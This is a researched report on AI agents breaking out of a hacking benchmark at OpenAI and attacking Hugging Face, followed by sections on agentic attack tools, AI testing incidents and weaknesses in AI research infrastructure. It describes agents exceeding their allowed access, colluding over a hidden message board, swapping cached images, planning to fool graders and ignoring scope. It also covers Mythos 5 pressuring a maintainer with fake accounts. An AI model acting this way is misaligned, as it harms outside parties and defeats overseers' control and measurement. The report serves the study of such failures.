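JFrog has released a fix for all its customers, but organizations that run Artifactory on their own machines, as OpenAI did, have to install it themselves. Many other organizations use Artifactory, and in September the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) relayed reports that attackers were exploiting another flaw in it.

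### A benchmark image swapped in the cache

The attack that began on 9 July targeted the mirror's trusted copies. In each ExploitGym task, the agent must break into a target program that runs in a separate container and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. If the agent could replace the target with its own program, it could get the flag easily.

The agents found a flaw in how the mirror stored container images. It let them save their own image under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, a related benchmark. Any machine that then requested the trusted image might have received the agents' image instead and run it automatically.

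OpenAI confirmed that the swap in the cache worked, but found no evidence that any other workload had fetched or run the false image. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents build easier versions of many targets and place them in the cache, but never saw the mirror deliver one in place of the original. They thought the plan might have been unable to work, because the test may never have fetched its targets from that cache.

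A target had to restart before it could load a new image, so agents with little time left tried to crash their own targets. An agent whose target didn't come back would almost certainly fail its task. One coordinating agent let a volunteer attempt the crash only on condition that it "accept permadeath".

If the swap had worked, a model could have scored well by breaking into a program that other agents had weakened for it. That would have been a measurement problem as well as a security problem, because OpenAI uses such scores to decide which safeguards a model needs.

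### The warnings OpenAI received

More than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. The report doesn't describe any action that followed.

A more specific alert came on 27 June, when a security tool detected something in the research network scanning other machines for open connections. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and worked out that the agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The responders therefore understood most of what was happening two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

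On 5 July, responders found an unauthorized account, unauthorized repositories and programs that could run commands on the mirror. They responded quickly, as a security team usually would to a hacked server. But they had repaired only one flaw, and the company then restarted the same kind of test with agents that had already shown they would look for others. Colleagues had identified the agents' message board a week earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about it or understand why it mattered.

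OpenAI judged this differently in two documents published on the same day in August. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they "should have". The evidence from 27 June supports "should have", because by then the responders knew what the agents were doing and had the chance to stop them.

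OpenAI also had monitoring software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used these monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in which the agents broke out. The agents often wrote openly about their plans, so their reasoning contained plenty of signs that the monitors could have detected.

### Tasks that no model had solved

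ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board in July. To compare the two groups, divide each group's share of the discussed tasks by the number of tasks in the group:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

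Some of the unsolved tasks may just be very hard. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the flaw the agent is supposed to use, according to Wijk and colleagues. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 unsolved ones. If the estimate is right, models had already found flags for some of these tasks by other routes, which OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted because it checked only the flag.

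OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents with higher reasoning limits were more likely to join the board. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of the impossible tasks, because an agent with a solvable task can finish early and has less time to look for other options.

According to OpenAI, training is part of the reason an agent would attack a server when given an impossible task. During training, agents receive a reward for completing a task and become more likely to repeat whatever earned it. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the hidden original into its answer and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control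 of the machine and used that control to change the time, and OpenAI rewarded that too.

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. This may be because rewards taught the model to probe. But models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model might notice more ways around an obstacle even without being rewarded for using them.

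Training may have encouraged the message board too. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and it thinks the models kept doing this when they didn't have the tool. In the run it examined, unauthorized communication stayed about as common throughout, but serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the right one for any task without attacking anyone. But the agents had also read the benchmark's published paper, which says that an agent must use the intended flaw as well. They concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating.

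OpenAI's grader ran no such check, so the agents' days of attempted deception did not improve their scores.

This is why Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the grader. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. The two motives also overlap, because another agent's record could show how the grader had treated that agent.

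In its first disclosure in July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Its August post is closer to the investigators' view. It says many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the grader.

The agents' written reasoning is fairly good evidence of their motives. They planned there to fool the grader and made no visible effort to hide it, apparently because they assumed the grader would not read their reasoning.

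Agents also helped each other. Some ended their own runs early so that a hidden script could report how the grader behaved. One agent promised to try crashing its own target but stalled until another argued that the result would "save hundreds".

Many agents knew they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that thought about warning a human and found between three and six, none of which tried to.

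### How much the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, no more than about 6% used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

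The count of agents on the board is fairly reliable. The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, so OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because an AI model judged which agents were attacking.

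That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to say clearly that an agent had been malicious and deceptive in submitting hostile code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The investigators found no sign that the model was lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

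OpenAI also barred the investigators from running the research model and let them publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. That was enough to follow the work on the image cache and see the agents become administrators of the mirror on 13 July. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and what happened to OpenAI's systems afterward. For the events of May and 19 July, and for the claim that nobody ran the false image, the public has to rely on OpenAI and CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired.

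### Did production instructions cut this behavior a hundredfold?

OpenAI argues that its customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way because its products have protections that the tests lacked. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it uses for testing research models with the setup of a finished product. That setup includes its own system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task) and harness (the software that gives the model its tools and controls what it can do). OpenAI says the rate can drop more than a hundredfold with the product's setup.

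The company's descriptions of this result don't quite match. In the technical report's detailed account, the experiments are "preliminary" and use the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An earlier passage in the same report and the August post both omit "preliminary" and name ChatGPT instead of Codex. OpenAI may have run two experiments, or one of the names may be a mistake.

A clear instruction to stay within the scope of their task might have been enough to stop many of the agents, since they recognized that they were leaving it. But the agents in July already had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and they worked for days to get around them. Those instructions covered how to solve the task and may have included little about leaving other systems alone.

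The experiment changed both the harness and the instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of the instructions. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested. It had stopped all use of the main research model by 25 July, so the figure may come from models that were already less likely to attack. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the test included other agents urging the model on, as agents did in July.

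OpenAI gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, and a hundredfold drop can still leave a problem when a company runs many agents. Suppose that 6% of 20,000 agents would misbehave under the generic instructions, where 6% is roughly the largest share that could have used the board in July. A hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,200 to 12. In July, one agent's request for help drew more than 50 others to the board within a few hours, so 12 agents might be enough to draw in others again unless the product's instructions also made agents less willing to follow one another.

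## Which other AI agents can do this, and who has them?

By December 2026, criminals and at least one group aligned with the Chinese state were using AI agents to break into companies' systems, and someone had used an agent to upload credential-stealing models to Hugging Face. When investigators identified the language model used in an attack, it was usually one anyone could rent or download. The models that score best on hacking tests are newer, and their makers restrict what the public can do with them, but downloadable models are only months behind.

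### An agent that exposed its own operator

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what appeared to be a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models. The repository contained a program that stole credentials from machines that loaded the model. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it for an unknown person.

According to ThreatRoundup, the agent exposed its own secrets when the program first ran, 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine the agent was working from. The program sent that machine's secrets to a place where outsiders could read them, including a database password, the key the agent used to reach its language model, and a list of the agent's tasks. The agent was also running a phishing server, which tricks people into handing over their passwords.

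The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to learn how a loading program would handle them. Five hours after publishing its first model, it published a second under a new name. This model had no weights, and Hugging Face's checks didn't flag it. By the end of the day Hugging Face had disabled the account's 13 repositories, and JFrog knew of no real victim.

The operator needed little to do this. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model older than the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July. The operator got GPT-5.4 through a reseller. Like many human uploaders, the agent relied on people carelessly loading a stranger's model, so it didn't have to find a new flaw.

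A careful person would have tested the program on a machine with nothing worth stealing. The agent didn't, which is how JFrog learned so much about it. If an agent tested its work properly, its upload might look like a person's, so nobody can tell from this case how many others there have been.

### A free tool for running hacking agents

The agent ran in ARTEX, a program that coordinates several AI agents through an entire break-in. Its author released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Vehent (2026) explains in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that ARTEX has no language model of its own, so it works with whichever one the user chooses.

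In a laboratory test by the Dutch government's cybersecurity center, ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for storing source code, in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). An outdated server is an easy target because attackers can look up flaws that newer versions have fixed. The July agents, by contrast, had to find the flaws in Hugging Face's dataset service themselves.

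Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public internet. The security company could see inside some attackers' control pages, where the attackers set a goal and left the agents to pursue it with little supervision. The count is a rough guide to the number of attackers, because some systems may belong to legitimate testers, one person can run several, and operators who keep their control pages off the public internet aren't included.

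On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups had been using ARTEX since at least August. Their targets included banks, governments, hospitals and semiconductor companies. Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, according to Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*.

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike found ARTEX files on the attackers' own machines, which is how it identified the tool. On 21 October Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to compromise an application shared by many customers of the software company ConnectWise. Vehent writes that these campaigns used mid-range open-weight models, which anyone can download, and no zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker).

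OpenAI could cancel the key that the November agent leaked, but a model's maker can't cut off attackers who run a downloaded copy on their own computers. Withdrawing the tool doesn't help much either. ARTEX's author took it down on 8 October, but copies and a paid edition remained in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor that may have given somebody else access to some would-be attackers' machines.

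### Ransomware aimed at trained models

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to restore them. In late June 2026, an AI agent carried out much of a ransomware attack on a database server. It got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. CyberScoop reported that the agent sent a corrected version of one of its programs 31 seconds after the original failed.

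The security company Sysdig discovered the attack and calls its operator JADEPUFFER. *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (Kapko, 2026) points out that the agent didn't carry out every step. A person had set up the infrastructure and the server that controlled the attack, according to Codekeeper's *First Documented Agentic Ransomware Attack Logged by Sysdig*. The agent made the rest faster and simpler for that person. Sysdig's description of the attack as "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making" is therefore a little too strong.

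Three weeks after its first report, Sysdig described a second program from the same operator, built to encrypt the files of AI developers. Its 180 targets included training data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Sysdig estimated that rebuilding a destroyed model would cost $75,000 to $500,000, and warned that many organizations don't back up their models as they do ordinary business files.

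Those figures can't apply to the largest models, which cost many millions of dollars to train. They are plausible for a company that has adapted an existing model to its own data. A published model is fairly safe from this kind of extortion, because the hub and its users have copies. A private model halfway through training may exist in only one place, and its owner would then have a strong reason to pay.

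### A model that attacked strangers without being told to

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so on their own initiative, mainly to learn how a test was scored. A model from another company did something similar that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

AISI had asked the agents to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The testers had set up the tasks incorrectly, and the tasks had no apparent solution. AISI thought this had pushed the models toward more transgressive methods, Cyber Daily reported. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards and given them access to the internet. It had not told the models to stay offline, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

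In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because the code, if accepted, could have reached everyone who installed the software. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

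A person reviewed the code before the project used it, whereas a hub opens a dataset automatically.

AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken 19 actions against outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

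Mythos 5 may have thought it was attacking characters in an exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

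This makes it unlikely that a simple misunderstanding explains the whole pattern. AISI (2026) identifies a contributing cause as failures of alignment, in which a model doesn't reliably act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat such behavior as evidence of a real problem even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

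Anthropic largely accepted the criticism. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company considered the model's overreach and dishonesty severe. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often but also remarked more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

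Awareness of being tested can't fully explain why the newer models hold back, because Mythos 5 also thought it was in a test and attacked anyway. But if the newer models hold back mainly because they suspect someone is watching, they may behave worse on a real hub.

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organizations for defensive security work, without the safety filters it builds into Fable 5, the model's public counterpart. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which other Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, after a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had let them onto the internet. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

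### What hacking scores measure

GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym's tasks, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That would be about 381 tasks if it was tested on all 898.

The score is hard to interpret because, by the creators' estimate, 30 to 40% of the tasks may be impossible. That would leave between 539 and 629 solvable ones. If GPT-6 Astra solved 381 of those, its success rate on solvable tasks was:

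381 ÷ 629 ≈ 61% to 381 ÷ 539 ≈ 71%

This assumes that OpenAI used the full benchmark and counted only break-ins through the intended flaw, which it did not do in July.

Even a corrected score would cover only part of what happened at Hugging Face. An ExploitGym task has one target, and the agent starts with the information that this target is supposed to contain a flaw. Someone attacking a hub has to find out whether there is a flaw, then move between machines without being stopped.

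Scores also vary with the age of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may have been harder.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, describes tests that more closely resemble the July attack. In the FrontierCyber test, GPT-6 Astra looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. A second test, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to plan a whole attack and recover from failures. Irregular compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack.

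| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores look low for a model that helped break into Hugging Face, but the July agents had numbers on their side. Suppose one agent has a 15% chance of finding a particular flaw, and 20 agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

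1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

The true figure would be lower, since copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. But one success was enough in July, because the agent that found a way in could tell the others.

### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and that AISI expected it to remain unbeaten for some time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the builders followed good security practice and did not plant a route in, so a model had to find weaknesses they had missed.

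GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

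Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But every run was against the same network, Zero Energy, so the result is much weaker evidence about networks in general.

The attack in the test was also easier than one on a defended hub would be, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

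With safeguards on, the public version of GPT-6 Astra would refuse much of this work. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), it refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Attackers can keep rewording a request, but a long attack needs help at many steps, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

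The absence of defenders matters less than it seems to. Hugging Face had defenders, but the July agents still went from one worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took less than half that time, so a team that responds the next morning could be too late.

The extra starting access in Zero Energy is its biggest difference from an attack on a hub. A stranger who uploads a dataset starts outside the company's network and first has to find a flaw in the software that opens the file. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of how quickly an agent could spread inside a hub than of whether it could get in. Irregular's search for unknown flaws is more relevant to getting in, and GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges in that test. However, a hub lets anyone upload, so an attacker can try many files.

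OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

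### When could anyone download such a model?

On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If the gap stays the same, open-weight models will match the best closed models of July 2026 in early 2027:

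July 2026 + 6 to 7 months = January to February 2027

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It looked at two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The weakest part of this calculation is its starting point, because both gaps compare models that outsiders can test, but an unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If that model was ahead of the public ones in July, open-weight models will take longer to catch up with it than the gaps suggest. The outside investigators couldn't run the model to measure whether it was ahead, or by how much. The last two rows of the table below show how a lead of three or six months, chosen only as examples, would change Epoch AI's estimate.

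| Gap between open and closed models | Research model's lead over public models | Open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months (AISI) | None | November 2026 to February 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) | None | January to February 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) | 3 months | April to May 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) | 6 months | July to August 2027 |

The dates could also be too late, because an attacker may not need a model as good as the research model. In July, an agent using the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face worker. Open-weight models can already do some difficult work of this kind. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Writing an attack from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the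 flaw was.

Someone with a comparable model would still need the computing power to run it at scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. A criminal with one rented server couldn't match that, although a state could.

Safeguards would do little to slow such an attacker. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow the model to help agents develop exploits. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

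*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), written in June before the Hugging Face break-in, argues that it is already too late to keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious users. The ARTEX campaigns have since shown this to be true for attacks on outdated servers and careless users. But a break-in like the one in July is harder to repeat, because Hugging Face has closed both of the flaws that let the agents in. An attacker with a downloaded model would have to find new flaws there, or look for another hub, mirror or research cluster with weaker protection.

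## How exposed is the rest of AI research infrastructure?

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers and AI agents found serious weaknesses in the servers that run models, the registries and mirrors that supply software packages, and the sandboxes where AI models run code. The makers of these systems have released fixes, but outsiders don't know how many labs were exposed or how many still run old versions.

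### Inference servers

An inference server loads a trained model and answers requests to it. A large model may need several processes or machines, which exchange messages. In 2024 the security company Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running language models, used pickle to rebuild Python objects from such messages. The connection required no authentication, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the server without uploading a file or persuading anyone to load a model.

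Meta replaced pickle with a format based on JSON. Oligo then found nearly identical mistakes in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, the open-source project vLLM, and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied the flawed code from one project to another, sometimes line by line. vLLM moved its users to a new engine, Modular adopted a different format, and Nvidia began checking that each message came from a sender with a secret key.

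Oligo also searched the public internet for connections of this type and found thousands, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many may not have been vulnerable, since other programs use the same messaging library safely. Oligo doesn't say how many would have run an attacker's code.

A second case involves Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which runs models from all the major machine-learning frameworks. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws that together could let an attacker without an account take over the server. The first flaw, an error message that leaked internal information, was minor by itself. An attacker who combined it with the other two could have stolen the models on the server, read users' requests or changed the models' answers.

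Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia released fixes 81 days later. According to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*, the same update fixed more than a dozen flaws in Triton. Wiz kept the details of the final step private, which protects users who haven't updated but prevents outsiders from checking how reliable the takeover was.

### A package with 3.4 million downloads a day

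LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, quarantined the package after about three hours, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM using a maintainer's credentials for publishing new versions, so it didn't need a flaw in LiteLLM itself. It stole the credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their automated build. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that five days earlier the group had published a malicious release of Trivy and tampered with 75 of the 76 labeled versions of the component that runs it in automated builds.

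Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the LiteLLM attack to a wider campaign that also reached npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and a second security scanner. Malicious versions of another Python package, telnyx, appeared three days after the LiteLLM attack.

Snyk says that LiteLLM has about 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, three hours would bring about 425,000 downloads:

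3,400,000 × 3 ÷ 24 = 425,000

The number of victims was probably much lower. Many automated systems install LiteLLM repeatedly, and those set to use an older version wouldn't have received the malicious code. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* puts the number of organizations with exposed credentials in the thousands, but that figure covers the whole Trivy compromise.

Package mirrors could make such an attack last longer. A mirror that fetched a malicious version during those three hours might have kept serving its copy after PyPI quarantined the original.

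### Forty-three fixes in five weeks

JFrog makes Artifactory, the program that OpenAI's agents misused as a message board and a way to the internet. Between 27 July and 28 August 2026, JFrog published advisories for 43 Artifactory flaws, rating one critical, 17 high, 23 medium and two low. Its list of advisories has only 20 entries from December 2021 to January 2026.

The attack probably led people to search Artifactory much more thoroughly, since the software is unlikely to have become so much worse in a month. Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for the July update credited eight of the flaws to OpenAI staff.

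The agents' methods resembled attacks that earlier flaws in JFrog's software had allowed. In July, the agents ran code by having Artifactory rebuild objects from a package, and they replaced a trusted image in its cache. In 2022, JFrog had fixed a flaw that involved rebuilding objects, and in 2024 it had fixed a critical flaw that allowed cache tampering.

ToolsLib (2026) reports that an attacker could combine several of the July flaws into a critical attack if the operator let people use Artifactory without logging in, which is disabled by default. This default gave OpenAI little protection because the agents already had a shared credential. The critical flaw that JFrog announced on 28 August was more dangerous to other companies because it could give an outsider administrator rights under the default settings.

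It isn't public how many of the companies that run their own copies of Artifactory have installed the fixes.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". That can only refer to the flaws the two companies knew about at the time, because agents became administrators of OpenAI's mirror again on 13 July through a different flaw. JFrog published its first advisories on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI first reported to it, so other customers had less warning than OpenAI.

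### Sandboxes, schedulers, trackers and coding agents

An evaluation harness gives an AI model a task, runs the code the model writes and records the result, so it has to run code that nobody has checked. The unprotected outside machine that the July agents took over was one of these harnesses.

The security company Check Point found a subtler problem in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. According to SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the sandbox blocked ordinary web connections but allowed code to look up the addresses of websites. These lookups could carry a user's data out and bring commands in. OpenAI fixed the problem on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it. A harness with the same gap could appear to have no internet access while a model inside it exchanged messages with the outside world.

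Cluster schedulers assign jobs to machines. They often put different people's jobs on the same machine and rely on containers to keep them apart. Wiz has disclosed two flaws that let a program escape from Nvidia's containers, and its researchers used this type of escape at DigitalOcean. Nvidia has since fixed its container software.

Experiment trackers record the settings and results of training runs, and many also store the trained models. Researchers who would hesitate to load a stranger's pickle file may readily load one from their team's tracker. Anyone who can write to the tracker could exploit that trust, much as the July agents tried to exploit trust in the images in OpenAI's mirror.

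A coding agent that reads a hub page has a different weakness, because it can treat text on the page as an instruction. Three of the malicious GGUF models from November 2026, which Hugging Face has disabled, relied on this weakness. The method needs only an agent that obeys the text and has permission to run commands, so it works even without a faulty parser.

| System | Case | Found or traced by | Severity | What an attacker could reach | Fixed |
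|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference servers | Pickle messages in Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and Max Server | Oligo Security | 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 in most ratings | The server, and possibly the rest of its cluster | October 2024 to June 2025 |
| Inference server | Three combined flaws in Triton | Wiz | Critical, according to Wiz | Models, users' requests and answers | 4 August 2025 |
| Package registry | Malicious versions of LiteLLM | Snyk, Datadog Security Labs and BoostSecurity | About three hours online | Credentials on machines that ran the package | Quarantined on 24 March 2026 |
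| Package mirror | First group of Artifactory flaws | OpenAI, for eight of them | Medium to high; critical in combination | Stored packages and administrator rights | Advisories on 27 July 2026 |
| Code sandbox | Hidden channel out of ChatGPT's sandbox | Check Point | No evidence of abuse | Data in a user's conversation | 20 February 2026 |

Severity scores run from 0 to 10, and 9 or more usually counts as critical. Raters often disagree. The Hacker News (2025) gives scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 for the flaw in Meta's software, and DigiconAsia gives 8.8 for Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, while Oligo cites 9.3. The score also can't reflect a particular lab's network, so a server with a critical flaw may be fairly safe if only two trusted machines can reach it. The Triton case, by contrast, began with a leak that looked minor.

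### How a parsing flaw becomes a serious breach

A flaw in the software that opens a file usually gives an attacker one secret or one machine. The attacks on OpenAI, Hugging Face and LiteLLM went much further because of shared components, credentials that the program opening the file could access, or credentials left where others could find them.

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that one shared component, the package mirror, undermined OpenAI's sandboxes. Each agent had its own container, but the mirror connected the agents to one another and to the internet.

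Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) argues that mirrors, build systems and test harnesses become part of the security boundary whenever they stand between an agent and the internet. OpenAI's mirror was one of the main barriers around models the company was testing for hacking ability, though operators often think of a mirror as a convenience for installing software.

What an attacker can do after exploiting a program depends on which credentials that program can reach. The dataset worker at Hugging Face could read secrets for the company's production systems, so even a flaw that only disclosed files was serious. 凤凰网科技's *揭秘AI入侵Hugging Face全过程* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the agents obtained a private key for creating valid login tokens. They could in theory have used it to make new credentials for themselves.

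One GPT-5.6 agent got in through the dataset service, as did the agents that gained administrator-level access, but the cluster refused its requests for stored secrets. The agents did different amounts of damage mostly because they found different credentials.

The LiteLLM attack followed the same pattern. Many companies used the Trivy scanner, and LiteLLM's build kept a publishing credential where a compromised scanner could take it.

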